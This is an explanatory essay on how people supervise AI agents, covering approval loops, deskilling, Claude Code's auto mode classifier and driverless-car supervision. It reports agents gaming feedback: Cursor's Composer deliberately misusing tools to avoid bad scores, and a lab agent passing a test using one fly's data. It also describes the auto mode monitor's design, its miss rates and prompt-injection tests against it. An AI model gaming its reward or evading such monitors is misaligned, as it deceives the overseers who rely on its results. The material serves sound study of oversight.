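There seems to be no published breakdown of how much each method has contributed to leading models. The most direct evidence comes from *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, which describes the training of Cursor's coding agent, Composer. They say that developers train such models mainly in simulated coding environments. Cursor adds training on real users' responses, because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. In one comparison, this extra training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's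 code and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. These gains are useful but small, and the agent had already learned most of its skills from other training.

A correction contains more information than a test result because it shows which step went wrong, while a test gives one verdict on a whole run. In Li and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with DAgger did better than agents trained on test results, although the latter trained on only 293 tasks instead of 2,338. But a developer can repeat a test almost for free, and can get corrections from a stronger model instead of a person. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes that models learn from what happens during real use, without human labels. For example, a refund agent might learn from the payment system's error messages.

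People are harder to replace on tasks where no test of the work exists. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) argues that such tasks will still need expert supervision, which will become more expensive as models' work becomes more complex. The paper's methods got all or nearly all of the benefit of expert feedback with as little as a twentieth of it, though a language model stood in for the expert. For the shop, this suggests that the employee's corrections are most valuable on judgments that software can't check, such as whether to believe a customer.

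### When approvals teach the wrong lesson

Corrections improve an agent only if the supervisor is paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which a tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads well, the developer treats the approval as a sign of success, and the next version of the agent produces more plans that read well. These are easier to approve without thinking, so the reviewer's attention declines further. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer rewards approval and approval no longer means that someone has checked the work.

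Cursor's simplified scoring can be used to estimate how attentive a supervisor must be. Suppose a refund agent earns 0.75 points when an employee approves a payment, loses 0.25 when she rejects it, and gets nothing for asking her what to do. If she catches 90% of bad refunds, proposing one loses 0.15 points on average, so an unsure agent does better to ask. If she catches only 13.6%, as the supervisors did in the experiment mentioned earlier, proposing a bad refund earns 0.61 points on average. A good refund would still earn more, but an agent that can't tell good refunds from bad ones would learn to guess. She has to reject more than 75% of bad refunds for proposing one to lose points on average.

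Mitchell and colleagues call their loop "potential" and haven't measured it, but agents do learn to exploit feedback from real use. Cursor's training data for Composer originally excluded any case in which the agent used a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make such errors deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. At Airbnb, training on workers' preferences alone raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the score for citing the right sources from 0.123 to 0.109. When Airbnb kept only the replies that workers had used, the citation score rose to 0.137 and some of the gain in helpfulness remained.

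Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in simulations, because people who need working code will complain. This argument is stronger for code that soon fails than for a refund that is $10 too high. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent might learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to inspect. Like Weber and Taneja, they recommend planting errors, and they also recommend checking approvals against independent measures before using them for training. Without such checks, a shop could make fewer corrections every month even though its agent had only learned how to get approval.

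### When supervision speeds up autonomy

Supervision should speed up autonomy most when an agent is new to a job, often makes mistakes that software can't detect, and has a supervisor who knows the right answers and explains them. The corrections also have to reach the developer. If the log records only "rejected", or the business never shares it, the supervisor prevents losses but teaches the agent very little.

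Supervision is a good way to improve a poor agent, but each new correction costs more as the agent gets better. If a review costs $2 and the agent makes a mistake in one refund out of 100, the shop pays $200 for each mistake it finds. At one in 100,000, it pays $200,000. By then, the developer would learn more cheaply by inventing difficult cases or by asking the employee to review only the refunds that the agent is unsure about.

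Learning from corrections can also delay an agent's permission to work alone, because each retrained version needs a new track record or proof that it is no worse than the last. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours. If a shop's agent were updated that often and handled 1,000 refunds a day, each version would handle about 200. By the rule of three, even 200 refunds without an error would not rule out an error rate as high as 1.5%. At some point the shop has to stop the updates so that one version can build up a track record, and the employee then keeps checking refunds for months without the agent learning from her corrections.

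## How well people supervise agents, and what replaces them when they do not

A record of supervised work and a collection of the supervisor's corrections are worth little if she doesn't notice mistakes. Researchers studied this problem in industrial plants and cockpits for decades before anyone deployed an AI agent, and they found that people tend to get worse at stepping in as the machine gets better.

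### Why better automation is harder to supervise

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of industrial plants. Engineers who automate a plant usually leave the operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes operators less able to do either.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when they most need their skill. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. In manually run plants, operators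 might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but they don't have that time when a machine fails without warning.

Watching is no easier. Laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it can weigh more information than a person, and faster, then checking its decisions in real time is what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" for any person.

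She also saw that the problem would get worse with time. The first supervisors of an automated plant had run it by hand and already had the skills, but their successors would have no chance to learn them. Catalini and colleagues' Missing Junior Loop is much the same idea, applied to AI four decades later.

Some of these problems matter less in an office. A clerk who finds that the refund agent has gone wrong can stop all payments and take an hour to think. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. But a clerk who reads hundreds of correct refunds in a row has the same trouble paying attention as a plant operator.

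Researchers later pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation was associated with better performance while the machine worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34), and with a poorer understanding of what was going on (−0.29). The harm was most likely to appear when the machine went from helping people analyse information to choosing an action for them. This suggests that an agent that proposes a refund amount and waits for approval is riskier than one that only flags suspicious refunds.

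Only about half of the experiments measured what happened after a failure, and most used simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex workplace. The direction of the effect fits Bainbridge's argument, but its size in a real shop or hospital is unknown.

### Do skills really fade?

The most direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors perform without such a system once they are used to it. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors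 found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

A fall of six percentage points is large enough to harm patients. But the study was not randomized, so a change in the mix of patients or the time of year may explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to build, so the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled.

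A newer trial in Norway didn't find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
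|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group differed significantly from where it had started, after adjustment for differences between patients where these mattered. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

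The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by between 11% and 47%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the plausible range is from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A fall of 11% to 24% would fit both, although the studies counted different kinds of growth. In both countries, the doctors kept doing colonoscopies themselves. A clerk whose agent handles every refund gets no such practice, so her skills could fade faster.

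### When a supervisor makes things worse

A supervisor can also do harm by overruling a machine that was right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, where about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

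| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in cases where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, in cases where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

One set of experiments in the collection shows the pattern. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

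If this holds for agents, a supervisor improves the results only until the agent becomes better than she is at the task, and after that she makes them worse. That would be a strong argument for the stepping-stone view. But these experiments mostly measured average performance, and a supervisor may be there to prevent rare disasters. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes in 1,000 refunds, of which nine cost $10 each and one costs $5,000. An employee catches the $5,000 mistake but wrongly changes 20 good refunds, at a cost of $10 each. Accuracy drops from 99.0% to 97.1%, but the shop is $4,800 better off.

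The experiments may also have put people at an unusual disadvantage. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical participant made about 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they did better (+0.30). These results are tentative because no experiment varied the feedback itself and the range for the second figure includes zero.

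The clerk who approves refunds is mostly in the worse of these positions, because the agent gives her a well-worded reason for each payment and she rarely finds out whether she was right to approve it.

People help most when their mistakes differ from the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of doctors and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI systems, because the two made systematically different errors. A company can measure whether this also happens when people supervise an agent, and in 2026 Anthropic published the numbers needed to do so.

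### How programmers supervise Claude Code

Coding agents are the best place to study supervision because they are the most widely used agents and their developers can count every approval. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code by default asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Users could also allow certain commands permanently or turn approval off altogether.

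Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, shows how people's habits change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them turned approval off completely in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts to when it stops.)

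Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. New users are in the loop, approving each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users are on the loop and step in when the work goes wrong. This is plausible, but there are less comforting explanations. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more relaxed from the start, or may bring harder tasks that need more correction. Interrupting also isn't always a safety measure. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

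Approving an agent's action does not prove that the user trusts the agent. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired, acting from habit or in a hurry to deliver. Developers therefore have little basis for treating such clicks as a lasting preference or using them as training data.

Anthropic also argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It notes that Claude Code's longest turns grew steadily, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. If capability were the only limit, they should have jumped with each new model. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites METR's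 estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

That last comparison is weak. Anthropic acknowledges that a time horizon isn't the same as a running time. A five-hour horizon at 50% success also shrinks to about four minutes at 99% under Ord's simple formula. Programmers can often tolerate failures because they can test code and throw it away, so the overhang may be real for them. A shop that can't get its money back may be giving its agent about as much autonomy as it should.

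### One dangerous command among many

The February figures measure how often people approve and interrupt, but not whether they notice danger. Measuring that requires knowing which actions are dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used the agent for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and a research firm recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

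The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check in which an AI model decides whether to allow each action. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The table shows how the testers' rejections and auto mode's blocks overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
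| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company required both to approve a command before it could run, it would stop 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, so the person would raise the share stopped by about half a percentage point.

A human reviewer would add little to the classifier, partly because she tended to miss the same commands. Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it let through. About one command in ten got past both the testers and the classifier. In the medical diagnoses, by contrast, people and machines made different mistakes.

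The testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is little evidence of poor supervision, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before it starts. A plan comes up once per task, in plain language, and the user knows what she wanted, whereas a permission request may be the eightieth that day and consist of a line of code. The rejections show that users are still willing to read something and say no. But users usually reject a plan because they disagree with how the agent would do the work, so the 39% doesn't mean that they catch 39% of dangers.

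There are several reasons to treat the 13.6% with caution. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, in a setting where nothing could go badly wrong. Programmers might look harder when their own files are at stake. Anthropic paid for the study, sells the product that performed better, and benefits if customers let agents run for longer. It also built the classifier to stop "clearly dangerous" commands. And it doesn't report how many harmless commands each side rejected in this experiment, although a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%.

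But even if real programmers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch fewer than half as many as the classifier.

Anthropic's evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

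### How the automated check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process that replaces the human approver:

1. Reading files and similar harmless actions go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can undo them.
2. For anything riskier, such as running a command or contacting a website, a quick filter answers yes or no. Anthropic tells it to block if in doubt.
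3. If the filter objects, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning through it, and makes the final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the action the agent is about to take. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so those can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions.

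Anthropic had to balance missing dangerous actions against annoying users by blocking ordinary ones. When it first described the system, it reported that the quick filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions drawn from real sessions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That miss rate came from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

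In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, doesn't necessarily mean agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. Other automated checks have the same weakness. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which they missed some oversteps when the requests were deliberately ambiguous. If a shop owner tells her agent to "sort this customer out", the instruction doesn't make clear whether a $400 refund is allowed. The owner knows, so there is reason to ask her about the plan even if she is very bad at checking commands.

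Outsiders have also tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In another test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through hidden instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with the checks off, so the models' own resistance explains most of that result.

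### From option to default

By April 2026, programmers could choose auto mode instead of approving commands themselves. Anthropic called auto mode's check a substantial improvement for people who had turned approval off, but "arguably a regression" for those who reviewed every action carefully. It warned against substituting the check for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

The August announcement made the check the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from August 14, but large companies still had to switch it on. On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week, and that large companies' administrators would get an email before the same happened to them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. As recently as May, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human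 Interaction Problem* (2026) had said that screening adapted to the risk of each action was an academic idea that no product used.

Many users had stopped supervising before Anthropic replaced them with a classifier, so for them the alternative to the classifier was no check at all. By June 2026, nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

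*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that damaged people's files and found that failures of user review contributed to the damage in 105 cases. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of permission requests in a session. In 31, the permission request didn't make clear what the command would do.

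Under the stepping-stone view, human approval would end once an agent had shown that it no longer needed it. In Claude Code, human approval stopped being the default because Anthropic showed that people were poor at checking the agent and that a machine did it better, not because it showed that the agent was safe enough to run unchecked. A company can therefore remove the human approver long before the agent's own record would justify it, provided that the replacement catches enough problems.

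Bainbridge wrote that because people can't watch for rare faults, an automatic alarm has to do it, but she then asked who would notice when the alarm wasn't working. A programmer who has seen auto mode make sensible decisions for six months will probably pay it no more attention than they paid to the old approval requests. Auto mode's classifier is also an AI model from the same company as the agent, so the two may share blind spots.

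### Could better design bring the supervisor back?

Mitchell and colleagues would draw a different lesson from the testers' failure. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that current agents wear their supervisors out, and that the companies that build and deploy them leave nearly all oversight to users without supporting the attention and judgment it requires. Agents produce more material than anyone can read, present it in whatever form suits the software, and ask for permission so often that people stop thinking.

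Passi and Singh make a similar case in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society. (Samir Passi is an author of both works, so they aren't independent.) The paper says a supervisor needs four things: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, a view of what it is doing, control over how it works, and the chance to intervene in time. Developers mostly provide the chance to intervene, because a pause button is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. To show how hard such an account is to get, Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Checking the agents' work would have meant reading 7,230 words.

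Passi and Singh also spent time in a biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research. One task was to measure how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. An agent used data from only one fly. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

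Supervision was easy in another task at the same laboratory, where an agent had to work out when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines didn't rise and fall in turn, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He could see this at a glance, without reading the log. But he had to know how flies walk, and the plot would still miss some errors, such as labels that were off by a single video frame.

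Mitchell and colleagues list many possible repairs. The table applies some of them to the refund agent, with a drawback of each.

| Repair | In the shop | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The employee writes down what she would pay before she sees the agent's proposal | It takes nearly as long as handling the refund herself |
| Reviewing in batches | She sees all the day's kettle refunds side by side | Customers wait longer |
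| Planted errors | The software occasionally shows her a refund that is wrong on purpose | She may stop trusting the agent, or her manager may use the results against her |
| Rotation and breaks | She reviews for an hour, then handles refunds without the agent | The shop needs more trained staff |
| Separate roles | Whoever has to clear the queue doesn't approve the payments | The shop pays two people |

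The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, adds that organisations should require supervisors to show they can override the system and to practise regularly without it. Bainbridge suggested much the same in 1983, including a short period of hands-on control in every shift.

Anthropic's experiment gives some idea of which fixes could work. Better information alone probably wouldn't have helped the testers, because the command they approved was clearly dangerous, though many real requests often show only a bare command whose effects are hard to guess. Rest wouldn't have been enough either, because testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Breaks and rotation might prevent the later fall to 5%, but they can't raise the catch rate above its starting level.

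Planted errors are more promising because they change what the supervisor expects to find. Suppose one refund in 1,000 is bad and an employee reviews 300 a day. She meets a bad one about every three days, too rarely to keep her alert. If the software plants three more a day, she meets 11 times as many. She can also find out at once whether she missed a planted one, feedback that most people in the experiments on humans and AI lacked. After 20 working days she has seen 60 planted errors. If she caught 54, the shop knows her catch rate is about 90%, give or take eight points.

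Bainbridge opposed making the computer fail more often for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. She mentioned an experiment in which people made every decision themselves and the computer only added to their work. The shop could reduce this risk by telling the employee right after each test that the error was planted, so she doesn't blame the agent. Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring people in this way is a form of workplace surveillance. They also cite early evidence that users dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

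The most effective fix may be to ask people for approval far less often. Suppose that one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous, and that the classifier has its early error rates, missing 17% of dangerous actions and flagging 0.4% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it would flag about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. A person who judged only the flagged actions would see 48 requests instead of 10,000, and because one in six would be dangerous, she would have good reason to read them. She couldn't catch the two dangerous actions that the classifier missed, but she would probably have approved those anyway if she had been reviewing all 10,000.

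Mitchell and colleagues accept such automated checks as a supplement, and also want to save people's attention for decisions that need judgment. Auto mode goes further. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to finish the task, and the user may never hear about the block. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what should happen after an automated check flags an action. There is little evidence on this yet, since nobody seems to have compared well-designed human review with a classifier on the same dangerous commands.

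### Where people still check

Approval of routine actions is disappearing fastest. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. She wrote the article for Anthropic about satisfied customers, but it is useful because they explain what they still refuse to hand over.

An engineer at Nuro, the self-driving company, uses auto mode for all the code he writes and runs three or four sessions at once. When the agent comments on a colleague's work for him, he switches auto mode off and reads each comment before it goes out. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, goes back to checking every step when the agent touches systems that customers depend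 on. He weighs the time he saves against how catastrophic a mistake could be, and says "you're still responsible for what happens".

They all kept approval for actions that affect someone else or are hard to undo, and none did so because the agent was bad at these tasks. Such actions are a small part of what agents do. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface appeared to be irreversible. If people approved only the irreversible ones, they would review eight requests in every 1,000 actions. They could keep doing so indefinitely without slowing the agent much, so the case for a lasting arrangement looks strongest for these actions.

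Live watching has a less certain future. In February it seemed to be replacing approval, as experienced users let the agent run and interrupted it more often. But a person can't watch four sessions closely, and nobody watches at night. The engineer at Nuro once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes to read in the morning. Nobody approved or watched the agent's individual steps during those seven hours, so they were fully autonomous. He supervised only by setting the task and judging the result.

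People also seem to supervise less as the work gets harder. In the February study, 87% of the simplest actions showed some sign of human involvement, compared with 67% of the most complex, and Anthropic considers both figures upper limits. Claude Code made up for some of this by stopping to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but in those cases the agent decides when people supervise.

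Supervision has worked best when people read an agent's plan beforehand and its finished work afterwards. This takes little time per task and lets people use what they know about their own intentions. It suits software unusually well because programmers can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic leaves open whether other fields will develop the same way. In law, medicine and finance, checking an agent's work may take a lot of effort, which could make people slower to trust agents.

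But reviewing results can wear people out too. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to describe what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The fruit-fly agent would have passed such a review. One engineer can reasonably review three code changes in a morning, but if every engineer has 30 to review, they may end up approving finished work as carelessly as the testers approved commands.

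## Self-driving cars and the two routes to removing the driver

Supporters of the stepping-stone view, including Cheng and colleagues, often cite cars as the precedent. But Waymo, the leading American company in driverless taxis, didn't follow the path they describe. In 2013, when it was still Google's self-driving project, it tried a supervised highway system on its own employees and abandoned it because the employees stopped watching the road. Tesla sold a similar system to its customers. By late 2026, both companies were carrying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel.

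### Google's trial with its own employees

Google began working on self-driving cars in 2009. By 2013 it had a system that could drive on highways while a person supervised, and it lent cars to a handful of employees with long commutes. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* retells the story as John Krafcik told it when he ran Waymo. The employees could take their hands off the wheel but had to keep their eyes on the road. They knew that cameras were recording them and that Google would take the car back if they broke the rules.

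The cameras filmed people texting, putting on makeup, using laptops and sleeping. According to *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), two former Google engineers told the journalist John Markoff that employees had also climbed into the back seat and out of an open window while the car was moving. Google stopped the trial after a few weeks. Krafcik said the sleeping was the deciding factor, and from then on the project aimed only to build cars that need no driver.

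Krafcik said that even an awake driver finds it hard to take over, having "lost contextual awareness". He also thought that improving the system would make the problem worse, because people would trust it more. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* includes a calculation that supports his view. If a car needed its driver once every 15,000 miles, an ordinary person would have to take over less than once a year, in situations too difficult for the software and with almost no recent driving practice.

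The trial was small, and the public knows about it only from the company and its former employees. Waymo also benefits from the story because it competes with companies that sell driver assistance. But the employees in the trial had better reasons to pay attention than most customers have, and some fell asleep even though they knew they were on camera. Warnings in a manual are therefore unlikely to keep customers awake.

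### How Waymo removed its test drivers

Waymo stopped relying on commuters to supervise its cars but kept using human supervisors. For years it paid trained operators to sit behind the wheel, and Schwall and colleagues replayed data from their takeovers in simulation. Unlike the employees in the trial, who were commuting, the operators were supervising the car as their job, so Waymo could train them, limit their shifts and replace them if they didn't watch the road.

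In late 2017, Waymo began driving some cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. A year later it opened a taxi service there, at first mostly with operators aboard. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group that insurers fund, dates Waymo's public driverless service to 2020 in Phoenix, 2022 in San Francisco, 2023 in Los Angeles and 2024 in Austin (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

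Waymo still goes through similar stages in each new city. First a specialist sits behind the wheel, then employees ride without one, then people from a waiting list, and finally anyone with the app. In July 2026, Waymo said it would soon begin the employee stage in San Diego and Tampa. By October 14, both cities had reached the last stage, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). In Dallas and Houston, the waiting-list stage alone had lasted about six months.

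Waymo also goes back to an earlier stage when it introduces a new vehicle. When it installed its software in the Hyundai Ioniq 5, it put a specialist back in the driver's seat, although its other cars had by then driven more than 200 million miles without one. Waymo can withdraw a permission, as it did in 2026 when it kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, then let them return gradually from the end of July (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

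This is staged deployment, but each permission covers a specific combination of software, vehicle and place. A long record in Phoenix doesn't qualify a new model of car to operate without a driver in Tampa. Most of the schemes for promoting AI agents are less strict. An agent working for a shop, for example, keeps its level of autonomy when the shop starts selling something new.

### Tesla's route

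Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a level 2 system, so the customer has to supervise it constantly. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued for selling such a system in a 2016 plan. He expected regulators around the world to want about 6 billion miles of driving before they approved cars without drivers, and Tesla's customers were already driving about 3 million miles a day. At that pace, they would reach 6 billion miles in five and a half years. Tesla gets its supervised miles from paying customers, whereas Waymo has to pay an operator for each one.

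Tesla's customers have paid a good deal for supervised Full Self-Driving. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* puts the number of customers with the system at 1.1 million in early 2026. Musk's pay also depends partly on the number of subscriptions (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla turns to car rental platform Turo for Full Self-Driving test drives*). Tesla would therefore have reason to keep selling the supervised product even if driverless cars never arrived.

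Tesla's customers had the same weakness as Google's employees. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) spent almost three years investigating crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had found 211 crashes in which the car hit something in front of it even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. Foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to have played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla had recalled more than 2 million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings, and NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether those warnings were enough. It has also investigated Full Self-Driving, including reports of cars that ran red lights.

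Expertise doesn't solve the problem either. Raffi Krikorian ran Uber's self-driving division before its fatal crash in 2018, and his team trained people to intervene when the software made a mistake. He used Full Self-Driving in his own Tesla for three years, at first only on highways and later on local roads. Then the car behaved oddly during a turn, he grabbed the wheel, and the car hit a wall. He later wrote that constant failures keep a machine's supervisor sharp, and that a machine that works almost perfectly is dangerous.

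Tesla opened its own taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with employees aboard as safety monitors. According to *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (Tangermann, 2026), Tesla offered some rides without monitors in January 2026 but quietly paused those rides within weeks. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the cars appeared to be driving without monitors again by August.

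Tesla's customers are still waiting for the car Musk has promised since 2016, one that would drive them anywhere. In October 2026, Tesla said that customers' cars would drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, explains that this means owners will be able to add their cars to Tesla's taxi fleet. The cars will drive themselves only where that fleet already operates, which is mostly small parts of six metropolitan areas, on slower roads.

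Tesla has gone further than Waymo in one respect, by selling a car with no steering wheel or pedals. In November 2026 it began selling the two-seat Cybercab to "select customers" (Digital Journal, *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'*, 2026). The car costs $29,990, plus $299 a month for the software (Sinkewicz, *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale*, 2026). Its owner can't supervise it in the usual way, because it has no manual controls to take over.

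A company may also keep a human at the wheel for reasons unrelated to safety. Tesla's taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still have safety drivers. Lambert says this is because California requires companies to hand over more data once they go beyond level 2, and Tesla doesn't want to.

### Level 3 in practice

At Level 3, the person must drive when the car signals them to. This level should come between Tesla's supervised system and a driverless car, but IIHS describes Level 3 cars as very rare.

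Audi announced a level 3 system for its A8 in 2017 and abandoned it in 2020 without activating it for customers. Honda leased 100 level 3 cars in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022 for heavy highway traffic at up to 60 km/h (37 mph), and later at up to 95 km/h. It also offered the system in California and Nevada. In January 2026 Mercedes paused Drive Pilot because few customers wanted it and it was expensive to build. The company focused instead on a level 2 system that works on many more roads but needs constant supervision.

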